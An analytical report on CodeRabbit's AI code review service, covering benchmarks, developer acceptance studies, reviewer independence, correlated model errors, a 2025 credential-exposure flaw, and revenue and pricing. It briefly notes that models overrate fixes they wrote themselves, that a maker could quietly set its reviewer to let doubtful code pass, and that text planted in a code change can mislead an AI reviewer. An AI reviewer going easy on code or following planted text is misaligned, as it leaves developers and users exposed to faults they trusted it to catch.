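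Martian's recall also differs from the usual measure because it counts only the problems that developers fixed. If a developer fixes only what CodeRabbit pointed out, CodeRabbit scores 100% on that pull request, even if both missed other faults. The precision figure has errors in both directions, because a correct comment lowers it if the developer ignores the comment, and a pointless suggestion raises it if the developer accepts the suggestion.

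Zhang and colleagues had experts judge 150 of the comments directly. The experts found that 60.7% described real issues, and the tools they rated as more accurate tended to have higher precision on the benchmark. For CodeRabbit, 17 of 32 comments (53%) described real issues. With so few comments, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

Differences in where teams use each tool also affect the scores. CodeRabbit's precision was 7.4 points below that of the other tools combined, but the gap shrank to 3.0 points after the researchers adjusted for nine differences, including programming language and the size of the code change.

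CodeRabbit's precision has improved since then, and its rivals have improved too. *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark* (Bansal, 2026) announced the company's early first place. By July it was fifth, according to *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Precision | Recall | F1 score | CodeRabbit's rank by F1 | Reported by |
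|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to February | 49.2% | 53.5% | 51.2% | 1st of 10 | Bansal |
| Late March to 20 April | About 55% | 49.9% | 52.3% | 4th of 15 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 30 July | 64.9% | 51.6% | 57.5% | 5th | Butler |

If Martian measured precision the same way throughout, the share of CodeRabbit's suggestions that developers acted on rose from about half to nearly two thirds within half a year. Greptile led in July with an F1 score of 60.8%, 3.3 points ahead of CodeRabbit, which still had the highest recall of the top five. A buyer would have little reason to prefer one to the other on these scores alone.

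The tools' combined recall fell from 59.9% for pull requests of up to 50 lines to 26.0% for those of 1,000 lines or more, and people most want help with large changes. The tools were hardly better at catching critical problems (about 38% recall) than minor ones (about 35%).

Martian also runs the tools on a fixed set of 50 pull requests with 136 known faults, and CodeRabbit does worse there. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this set to test a reviewer built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. The reviewer's F1 score was 36.4%, between GitHub Copilot's and CodeRabbit's. Bansal blames gaps in the list of faults, which cause real findings to be counted as false alarms. The gaps do exist. Zhang and colleagues found 41 groups of comments in which at least three tools raised the same concern and the list didn't include it. But the gaps affect every tool, including the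 one built on Haiku.

### Rankings from competing vendors

Several vendors have claimed first place on Martian's benchmark. *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench* (Eisenkot, 2026) reports that Baz led on precision. Qodo also announced that it ranked first, with 66.4% recall. That figure probably comes from the fixed set, since it is well above 53.5%, the highest recall Bansal reported on the live benchmark.

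These claims can all be true, because the ranking depends heavily on how much weight is given to precision. Zhang and colleagues found that 10 of the 15 tools ranked in the top five on at least one measure. The data don't fully support Bansal's claim that CodeRabbit finds more real bugs than any other tool, because Martian counts the problems developers fixed, and each tool reviewed different code.

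Vendors' own benchmarks deserve more suspicion. Qodo finished first in its own planted-bug test, with an F1 score of 60.1%, and Augment finished first in a test it adapted from Greptile's. Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* (2026) compares the company's reviewer with CodeRabbit and six others on 67 bugs that had reached production. A vendor that chooses the code, the list of faults and the scoring rules can favour its own product without falsifying anything. The individual examples may still help a buyer compare the tools' comments on the same bug.

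### What the strongest models catch

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, is the best evidence on what the underlying models can do, because every model reviewed the same changes, but it doesn't include CodeRabbit. The public part contains 1,000 review tasks, each with one known bug, from 98 open-source projects. The researchers ran the models through the command-line version of GitHub Copilot without telling them there was a bug.

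Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5's result is slightly better than the two thirds Fagan reported for IBM's inspections, but the two lists of faults are too different to compare closely.

The models' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 tasks from two large private repositories. A reader could see the bug in the diff in 46.1% of the public tasks but only 22.8% of the private ones. The rest required knowledge of other files, the project or the running program. This matters for CodeRabbit because its business customers mostly have private code. CodeRabbit gathers information from outside the diff to find such bugs, but these results don't show how well that works.

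The benchmark doesn't measure precision either. Opus 5 made about six findings per change, and the benchmark checked only whether one of them was the known bug. The others could have been real faults or false alarms.

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends on how they compiled the list of bugs. About half were included because a human reviewer had caught them, so human reviewers automatically score about 50%, and Opus 5 catches 64.2% of the other half. A team whose reviewers approve changes after a glance would catch a smaller share.

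Human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while the models were better at noticing severe bugs. That is a reason to use both, particularly when a missed fault would be expensive.

A better model may not improve every product as much as Opus 5 improved Copilot's reviews. Zhang and colleagues built a reviewer with a fixed way of gathering information and ran it with three combinations of models. Each combination found 48 of the known faults, although the faults they found differed. In a simpler reviewer that sent the diff to a model once, the choice of model changed recall, the share of known faults found, by up to 15.4 percentage points. How much CodeRabbit gains from a new model therefore depends on the rest of its software, which competitors can't buy from OpenAI or Anthropic.

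### How often developers act on the comments

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed field study of CodeRabbit. It covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had answered in 239 open-source repositories between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the remaining 7.3% with colleagues.

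Of the CodeRabbit comments that developers rejected, 42% were valid, but the developer had deliberately chosen the weaker solution or preferred another style. Another 43% described problems that didn't exist, and most of the rest were outside the purpose of the change. False alarms thus made up about a quarter of all the comments in the study.

These comments aren't a fair sample of CodeRabbit's work, because developers had answered fewer than one in ten of the 332,693 comments it left in these repositories. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can just fix the code, so the true acceptance rate may be higher. Acceptance also rose by about half a percentage point a month during the study, and the data are more than a year old.

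Other studies give very different rates. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects and counted about 71% as useful, meaning that a person marked the discussion as resolved or said they had fixed the problem. Developers can also mark a discussion as resolved just to clear it from the page, so 71% is probably too high. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved.

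*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, checking whether suggested code ended up in the project. It covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI reviewers, including CodeRabbit, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions made the code longer and more complex than the adopted human ones did.

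Some of that gap may reflect the reviewers' authority more than the quality of their reviews. An author often needs a colleague's approval to merge a change, so ignoring the colleague can delay the merge, whereas most teams let authors ignore the software. At least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

The rates of 17%, 36% and 71% differ mostly because the studies count different things, and partly because they cover different tools. None of them measures precision. Together with Martian's scores, they suggest that developers in 2025 ignored or rejected a large share of AI comments, and that the best tools had improved noticeably by mid-2026.

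### Merge times and escaped bugs

A correct comment from an AI reviewer can still make no difference, for instance if a colleague would have caught the same fault soon after. Researchers have to compare reviews with and without an AI reviewer to find out what it adds.

Few studies compare code reviews done with and without AI, and their results are mixed. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which experienced developers reviewed code with comments from a language model. The developers found more minor issues, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones, finish sooner or feel more confident. The comments drew their attention to the places the model mentioned. In an earlier company study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

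*The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) reports that merge times were more than 60% shorter when developers used GPT to help with a pull request. But developers decided when to use it, and may have picked changes that would have merged quickly anyway. The study also covers an assistant that developers consulted, rather than software that comments on every change.

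*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested whether AI review improves agents' code. Agents fixed 12 known issues, a model from another company reviewed each fix, and the agent that wrote it could respond. In the 40 runs that finished, the review never changed whether the code passed a set of hidden tests. However, 12 issues is a very small sample, and the pass-or-fail results couldn't show improvements to code that already passed.

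No published trial appears to have counted the bugs that reach users with and without CodeRabbit. An advertisement beside Bansal's post promises to cut review time and bugs by 50% but cites no study. For investors, the lack of a trial is the biggest gap in the evidence, because customers pay for fewer failures in production, and benchmark results are only indirect evidence of that.

### CodeRabbit's and Anthropic's own figures

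When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Thorelli and Al-Hossami tested it for CodeRabbit on bugs whose locations the company already knew. They counted a bug as caught if the model reported it in a way a developer could act on. Astra caught 61.3%, compared with 59.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.2% for Claude Opus 5. CodeRabbit's headline figure of about 4% more bugs than Sol is a relative gain, equal to 2.3 more bugs caught out of every 100.

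Astra's lead was larger on difficult changes whose effects reached other files, where it caught 57.1% of the bugs, compared with 47.6% for Sol and 42.9% for Opus 5. These percentages match 12, 10 and 9 bugs out of 21. If the set is that small, Astra's 20% relative lead over Sol comes from two bugs, and another run could erase it. Thorelli and Al-Hossami call the overall result early and directional.

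At OpenAI's list prices, Astra costs 2.5 times as much as Sol for the same amount of text, or $1.50 against $0.60 in CodeRabbit's example. That is a lot to pay for 2.3 percentage points on an ordinary change, but it could be worthwhile for a change that affects many files.

Opus 5's score of 50.2% is also far below the 71.9% that Yang and colleagues measured for the same model. The two tests used different bugs, instructions and software around the model. The percentage of bugs an AI reviewer catches therefore means little without the name of the test.

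*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced a system in which several AI agents look for bugs and check each other's findings. The system reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

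The share of pull requests that received comments rose from 16% to 54%, which is an achievement if people had only been skimming them. But this figure doesn't measure how many of the comments were right, and comments about invented problems would raise it too.

The figure of less than 1% doesn't settle that question, because engineers may leave a finding unmarked without confirming that it is correct. They may fix the code without checking whether they need to, or never read the finding. Suppose the system makes 1,000 findings and engineers mark nine as incorrect. The error rate is 0.9% if they checked all 1,000, but if they checked only 30, it is 30% among the findings they checked.

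In the CodeRabbit data, developers' replies identified 7,570 of the tool's comments as false alarms, which was 24% of the comments they answered but only 2.3% of all the comments CodeRabbit had made in those repositories. By Anthropic's measure, the 2023–2025 version of CodeRabbit would have looked almost as accurate as Anthropic's system.

Anthropic's true error rate may still be low. The company says its engineers largely agree with the findings, and its system checks each suspected bug before reporting it. But the announcement doesn't explain what each agent looks for or why the system is better than others, as the AI researcher Nir Zabari complained in a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*. A random sample of findings, each checked by an engineer, would be much more convincing.

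### What an AI reviewer can't judge from the code

Some of CodeRabbit's rejected comments were wrong because of facts that weren't in the code under review. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit warned that a web page might keep loading more results forever. The developer replied that this couldn't happen because the server decides whether there is another page. Giving CodeRabbit more information, such as the server's code, could prevent this kind of mistake.

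In another example, CodeRabbit recommended that a function handle errors. The advice was technically sound, but the developer had left error handling out on purpose, having decided that speed mattered more while the program was still a prototype. Nothing in the function recorded that decision. Rejections of this kind became more common over the two years of the study, while the share of rejections for invalid comments fell.

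Written explanations help AI reviewers but can also mislead them. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes missed bugs because they trusted inaccurate descriptions of the change or comments in the code. A human reviewer can make the same mistake, but may also remember what the team recently agreed. More than 95% of the AI comments that Zhong and colleagues studied proposed an improvement or reported a defect, whereas human reviewers also asked why the author had made a change and explained how the project worked.

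The loyalty scheme that an agent added to the online shop's discount codes might have no bugs. If CodeRabbit reads the ticket, it can point out that the ticket covers only discounts. But it can't tell whether the shop's owner asked for the scheme in a meeting, would be pleased to have it anyway, or can't afford the rewards, so somebody has to ask her.

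## What an independent reviewer is and whether it matters

CodeRabbit's investors expect buyers to want an AI reviewer from a separate company, though a reviewer can be excellent without coming from one. In CodeRabbit's press release, Eisenstecken of Atomico predicts that organisations will increasingly need "independent governance layers" to check software. Gill used almost the same phrase when CodeRabbit announced its Series B in September 2025.

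Gill gave his reasons in Hoffman's podcast interview, *CodeRabbit CEO Harjot Gill on software's new bottleneck*. The episode is billed as explaining why you should never let a coding agent review its own work. Gill said the review needs a clean session because the agent's own session is already "polluted" and the agent is too agreeable to question its earlier decisions. Hoffman, whose firm Flex Capital owns shares in CodeRabbit, then moved on to another subject. But Gill's answer is only a reason to start a new session, which the company that makes the agent can also do.

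### Company, model and session

A reviewer can be independent in three ways. It may come from a separate company with no stake in the agent that wrote the code, and so no reason to play down its faults. It may run on a different model, which might notice faults that the agent's model tends to overlook. Or it may work in a fresh session, reading the code without seeing the conversation in which the agent wrote it and justified its choices. Many reviewers are independent in only some of these ways.

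| Who writes and who reviews | Separate company | Different model | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes, a new Claude session reviews | No | No | Yes |
| GPT writes, CodeRabbit reviews with a GPT model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude writes, a GPT model reviews, both inside one vendor's product | No | Yes | Yes, if the product starts a new session |
| An agent writes, a person reviews | Yes | Yes, in that a person isn't a model | Only if the person didn't direct the agent |

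The vendor in the third row could be GitHub, whose Copilot can run models from several companies. If a GPT model reviews code that Claude wrote, the two models come from different companies, but GitHub sells the agent that wrote the code and would prefer customers to be satisfied with it.

A human reviewer's independence depends on their part in the work. The developer who gave an agent its task has read the agent's explanations and wants the change merged. A colleague who opens the pull request the next morning hasn't read those explanations and isn't already hoping to merge the change, so they are the most independent reviewer in the table.

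CodeRabbit's independence is mainly commercial, because it is likely to use the same model as the coding agent often. Whenever it does, it belongs in the second row. The models that Thorelli and Al-Hossami tested for CodeRabbit all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents write much of the code it checks. Gill told Hoffman that CodeRabbit chooses the mix of models itself and doesn't let customers pick. A team that writes its code with OpenAI's agent therefore has no simple way to make sure a different model reviews it.

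### How a shared blind spot lets faults through

A fault reaches users if the author makes it and the reviewer then misses it:

P(fault ships) = P(author errs) × P(reviewer misses, given that the author erred)

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent writes 1,000 changes and 100 of them contain a serious fault. If the reviewer misses 40% of the faulty changes, 40 ship. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and misses 70%, then 70 ship.

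The two reviewers could score the same on a benchmark. Benchmarks usually measure the share of faults a reviewer finds in code by many authors, so a model might miss 40% of those faults but 70% of the kind it tends to make itself. A buyer needs to know how often the reviewer misses faults made by the buyer's own coding agent, and vendors rarely publish that.

A different model isn't necessarily a better reviewer, because it may be weaker. If it shares none of the author's blind spots but misses 75% of all faults, the author's own model is still the better reviewer.

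### Programs written separately can fail together

Long before language models existed, engineers asked whether separate authors make separate mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method is most reliable if the versions fail on unrelated inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to join the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

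Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were unrelated. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

In some of the shared faults, programmers forgot a special case, as in the online shop's mistake with orders of exactly $50. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of those angles. The students' training doesn't explain the overlap, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

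Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Coding agents usually run tests before they open a pull request, so if the second explanation is right, the faults left for an AI reviewer to find may be the ones that other models also tend to overlook.

The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written by programmers who mostly had less than a year of work experience. Supporters of N-version programming objected to it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also didn't study review,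 and a programmer may notice a mistake in someone else's code that they would have made themselves.

Coding agents also make the same mistakes as each other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 opening tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

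A reviewer from a different company can't easily fix an ambiguous specification. If the shop's ticket says "free delivery over $50" and the owner means $50 or more, one company's agent may write code that excludes orders of exactly $50, and another company's reviewer may approve it, because both have read the ticket correctly.

A second opinion is less useful when the reviewers share some blind spots, but it still helps. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases, and more than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

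*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between models' errors more directly. On one leaderboard, 71 models each answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions that had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

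After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, the researchers found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by about two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on another. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of code, using another company's model for review will help less as models improve. But multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers than programming tasks, so the figures don't transfer directly to code review.

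Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. This bias did not depend on a commercial motive, so a separate company's code reviewer could make the same mistake if it runs on the model that wrote the code.

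### What a fresh session or a different model adds

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for Gill's advice. In the study, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The paper compares ratings given in the conversation where the model wrote the fix with ratings of the same fix in a new conversation.

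In a new conversation, the models rated a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they were asked for the rating later in the original conversation, and to 89% when they wrote and rated the fix in a single reply, mainly because they gave faulty fixes higher ratings. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code didn't cause the bias by itself, and letting models reason more didn't reliably remove it.

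A fresh session therefore removes much of this bias without a new model or supplier. But the ratings covered whole fixes, and a reviewer also has to find the faulty line.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by a fresh session of the same model with review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. A fresh Claude session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%. The difference could easily be chance. On the code alone, fresh Claude was slightly ahead, at 40.7% against 37.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, scored 24.0% overall.

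One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

Song found almost no benefit from a fresh session, which improved Claude's score by only 1.5 percentage points. That seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, but their comparison is cleaner because they changed only where the code appeared, whereas Song's fresh reviewer also lost access to the original request. Song's material was in Korean, nobody checked how accurately a program matched the findings to the planted errors, and Song couldn't verify some of the Claude records against the model's raw output.

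*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run the code, and had to submit a final program. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
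|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

In the study, GPT wrote 33 programs that failed. A second GPT session left 12 of them (36%) unfixed, and Claude left seven (21%). The different model was the better reviewer of GPT's code, though the same model also fixed most of the failures.

Claude wrote only ten programs that failed. Claude and GPT each left seven of these unfixed, so using a different model as the reviewer gave no advantage in fixing them. GPT also broke 13 of Claude's working programs, while Claude broke three of its own. In one case, GPT replaced a correct method with one that failed.

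Claude was the stronger programmer in this test, so its success with GPT's code may reflect ability more than different blind spots. The problems were also self-contained puzzles, and at least one of the "fixes" only removed formatting that had stopped the grader from reading the program. CodeRabbit usually posts comments instead of replacing the code, so a developer can reject a bad suggestion. If an agent automatically acts on every comment, a reviewer weaker than the code's author could do the same kind of damage GPT did here.

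These studies support reviewing code in a fresh session with the strongest model available. A second strong model may catch more faults, particularly if it is better than the one that wrote the code. The models in all three studies are now several releases old, and none of the studies tested whether it matters which company sells the review.

### Whether the reviewer has to come from another company

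The maker of a coding agent may know the agent's weaknesses best. It can study the agent's failed attempts, including ones that customers never see, and train a reviewer to look for the same mistakes. Anthropic runs its own reviewer on nearly every pull request in the company. The reviewer once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say who or what wrote the line, but the example is evidence against assuming that a maker's own reviewer must be lenient.

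CodeRabbit, by contrast, has the advantage of seeing the work of agents from many companies. Gill told Hoffman that the company uses what it learns from reviewing open-source projects to improve its instructions and its choice of models. Each maker knows its own agent in more depth, and nobody appears to have tested which kind of knowledge helps a reviewer find more faults.

Commercial independence matters most where the interests of a coding agent's maker and its customers differ. The maker has a reason to make the agent's code look ready to merge. It could, for example, set its own reviewer not to flag doubtful cases, and customers might never notice. There is no public evidence that any maker has done this, but buyers may still prefer to avoid the conflict of interest, just as shareholders prefer an outside auditor even when they trust the company's accountants.

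CodeRabbit has its own interests, however. It earns more if customers believe that agent-written code is dangerous, and it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for models. It also writes code and then reviews that code. Gill described an agent that responds to system alerts and support requests, and said that after CodeRabbit turned on such agents for its own code, it had more than 1,000 open pull requests. He also said that Datadog, which has since invested in the Series C, wants to write code.

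Gill has a more practical argument for a separate reviewer. Developers often use several coding agents and switch between them because they prefer how one model behaves or have used up their allowance on another. He says companies should let them do this but send all the code through one central review. Gill and Singh also promise a single system that works across agents, repositories and tools. If the shop replaced Claude Code with Codex next year, it could keep its review rules and everything CodeRabbit had learned from its developers' replies.

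That is a good reason to keep the reviewer separate from the coding agent, and it probably matters more to most buyers than incentives do. But a company with its own coding agent can also offer what Eisenstecken wants, software that can check code from any model. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, examines every new pull request in the repositories where a customer turns it on, whatever wrote the code.

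The fourth premise is plausible for a bank or carmaker that uses several agents and must show that someone else checked the agents' work. It is weaker for a small team that uses one agent, because it can get most of the technical benefit by having a fresh session or a second model review the code, without hiring another company.

### The cost of letting another company in

A company that writes code with Claude already lets Anthropic's model read that code, so using Anthropic's reviewer doesn't give another company access to it. Using CodeRabbit does, because it needs access to the whole repository, and permission to change code if it is to submit fixes.

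In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security, a Swiss cybersecurity company, found a serious flaw in CodeRabbit's service. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) reports that the flaw exposed CodeRabbit's passwords and keys, including those for its database and its accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic. One key let its holder act as CodeRabbit on GitHub. Amiet says this gave the researchers read and write access to a million repositories, including private ones.

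The figure of one million is the number of repositories CodeRabbit advertised at the time, which probably included some outside GitHub that this key couldn't open. The researchers tried the key on only a few accounts to avoid disrupting the service. Even so, more than 80,000 people and organisations had installed CodeRabbit on GitHub. An attacker could have copied their private code, or reached their users by replacing the programs they offered for download with malicious ones.

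According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled the affected tool within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three, and deployed a permanent fix within twelve. The flaw existed because the tool was running outside CodeRabbit's usual isolated environment. The company then checked its other services, found none with the same problem, and added automatic checks to prevent a repeat.

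CodeRabbit said its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or acted maliciously. That is reassuring, but the company was investigating its own systems. Customers and the public learned the details in August 2025, seven months after the fix. Amiet praised CodeRabbit's response and wrote that some other vendors had never replied to similar reports. He had earlier found two flaws in a product from Qodo, a rival, so the risk isn't unique to CodeRabbit.

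A single flaw from early 2025, since fixed, is little evidence of how secure the service is now, but it shows how much damage a breach at a review company could do. An attacker who breaks into a review company may get the code of thousands of customers, rather than the code of just one company. Text inside a code change can also mislead an AI reviewer about whether the change is safe, whichever company runs the reviewer.

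A customer can limit its exposure by connecting only the repositories that need review. Gill told Hoffman that some customers want to host CodeRabbit themselves. Self-hosting protects their code from a breach at CodeRabbit, but they then have to maintain and secure the system.

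## Whether a separate review company can keep the business

Companies that want a reviewer separate from their coding agent have several to choose from, and others will settle for the reviews included in software they already pay for. To justify a $1.5 billion valuation, CodeRabbit has to keep its customers and charge them more than their reviews cost to run.

### What CodeRabbit earns

CodeRabbit is private and doesn't publish accounts. In August 2026 it said revenue had grown more than fivefold in a year but, as The Next Web pointed out, it didn't give the starting figure. The other available figures are for annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate. A company whose customers pay $5 million in subscriptions this month has an ARR of $60 million, even if it has never earned that much in a year.

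Two of those figures are estimates from *CodeRabbit* (2026), a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Another comes from Hoffman, who introduced Gill on his podcast as the head of a company with more than $50 million in ARR. Hoffman said his fund, already a shareholder, was about to invest in the Series C, so they recorded the episode before the deal closed. Gill didn't correct the number, and spoke of the company's needs changing as it went from 10 to 50. The latest figure is second-hand, from VibeTested, a directory of AI coding tools, which says CodeRabbit reported passing $100 million on 13 November.

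| Date | ARR | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About $5 million | Sacra's estimate |
| September 2025 | More than $15 million | Reported by Sacra, probably from the company |
| April 2026 | $40 million | Sacra's estimate |
| August 2026 | More than $50 million | Hoffman's podcast |
| November 2026 | More than $100 million | Company statement, reported by VibeTested |

The table's August figure of "more than $50 million" was more likely a round number that CodeRabbit had already passed than a close estimate of its ARR. Taken literally, it would mean that ARR grew by a quarter between April and August and then doubled in three months. ARR grew by about 15% a month from September 2025 to April 2026, and needed to grow by about 14% a month after that to reach $100 million by mid-November. At that rate, it would have been about $68 million in August. Sacra's figures imply roughly $12 million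 for August 2025, so ARR would have grown a little over fivefold in a year, as CodeRabbit said.

The figures are therefore consistent, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Sacra may have based its estimates partly on the company's own statements.

Investors often compare young software companies by dividing the valuation by ARR:

$1,500 million / $50 million = 30

$1,500 million / $100 million = 15

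The Series C investors paid about 22 times ARR, based on the more likely August figure of $68 million. If the November report is right, the same price is now 15 times ARR, because CodeRabbit reached $100 million after the investors had agreed the price. The Series B investors paid about 37 times ARR in 2025 ($550 million for a company with $15 million), and the multiple has fallen since then because revenue has grown even faster than the valuation.

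CodeRabbit's revenue comes from many small customers. It had more than 17,000 customers in August, so an ARR of $68 million is about $4,000 per customer. Its cheapest current plan costs $288 a year per developer, so the average customer would have about 14 developers on that plan, or fewer on a more expensive one. A few large contracts would raise the average, so most customers are probably smaller. Small teams that use one coding agent also have the least need for a separate reviewer.

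Gill told Hoffman that for a long time most of CodeRabbit's revenue came from developers who signed up on their own, and that it has since hired salespeople to sell to larger companies. Selling to those companies is slower and more expensive, but they have more reason to want an independent review.

None of these figures shows whether CodeRabbit makes a profit. It had about 250 employees when Gill spoke to Hoffman. It advertises on billboards and has covered whole railway stations with its name. It has also promised to spend more than $10 million on free reviews for open-source projects, equal to a tenth of its November ARR.

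### Paying by the developer or by the review

CodeRabbit charges a fixed price for each developer who opens pull requests. VibeTested lists three CodeRabbit plans, at $24, $48 and $72 per developer per month with annual billing, and large companies negotiate their own terms. Anthropic charges for its Code Review by the amount of text its models read and write. When Anthropic launched the product in March 2026, the average review cost $15 to $25.

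The difference matters most to a team that starts using agents heavily. Suppose a team of ten developers goes from 30 changes a week (130 a month) to 90 (390 a month). The table is based on one review per change, CodeRabbit's $48 plan and the middle of Anthropic's launch price range.

| | 130 changes a month | 390 changes a month |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit, total | $480 | $480 |
| CodeRabbit, per review | $3.69 | $1.23 |
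| Anthropic at $20 a review, total | $2,600 | $7,800 |

The CodeRabbit customer pays no more as long as the team stays within the plan's usage limits, so CodeRabbit has to run three times as many reviews for the same income. Sacra considers the pricing an advantage for CodeRabbit because revenue grows as more employees and agents produce code. Adding employees does increase revenue, but an agent that works through a developer's existing account adds changes without adding a paying user.

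CodeRabbit's average income per review is even lower, at about 96 cents. That is $100 million divided by about 104 million reviews a year, based on its rate of more than two million a week.

The true figure could be well above or below this. The review count dates from August, when ARR was probably nearer $68 million, which would make revenue 65 cents a review. Many reviews are also free. CodeRabbit doesn't charge open-source projects, and Sacra's *CodeRabbit GitHub Marketplace Growth* describes a free tier that allowed four reviews an hour. If half the reviews were free, the paid ones would bring in about $2 each at the November ARR. The count may also include repeat reviews of the same pull request.

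Even $2 is far below $15, but the two companies sell different kinds of review. Reviews by Anthropic's launch version took about 20 minutes on average, and Anthropic described it as more expensive than its lighter, open-source tool, which remains available. CodeRabbit reviews nearly everything a team submits, including trivial changes. A team could sensibly use CodeRabbit on every pull request and Anthropic's deeper review only on the payment code.

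Anthropic has also moved towards cheaper reviews since March. Customers can now choose quick, standard or deep reviews for each repository, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), so the launch price is a poor guide to what a quick review costs in December.

CodeRabbit earns too little per review to spend much on models. The example from Thorelli and Al-Hossami cost $1.50 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.60 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If an ordinary review used as much text, CodeRabbit would lose money on each one it ran with Astra and keep about 36 cents on each one it ran with Sol, before paying for its computers and staff. Most reviews probably use less text, and a large customer may get a discount. But these costs help explain why CodeRabbit adapted one of Nvidia's models for high-volume work instead of sending everything to OpenAI or Anthropic.

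### Who gains when models get cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of code review fell as fast, model usage that costs 60 cents per review today would cost less than 5 cents after one year.

If CodeRabbit's model costs fell, the company would benefit before its customers, who pay a fixed price per developer. It would keep the savings until it had to lower its prices. Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so they benefit as soon as Anthropic cuts its rates or a cheaper model becomes good enough.

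Extra reviews would use up some of the saving. Pull requests on GitHub grew about 2.5-fold in the six months to September, or roughly sixfold a year. If each developer's output grew that fast while the cost of a review fell 13-fold, CodeRabbit's model costs per developer would fall by only about half.

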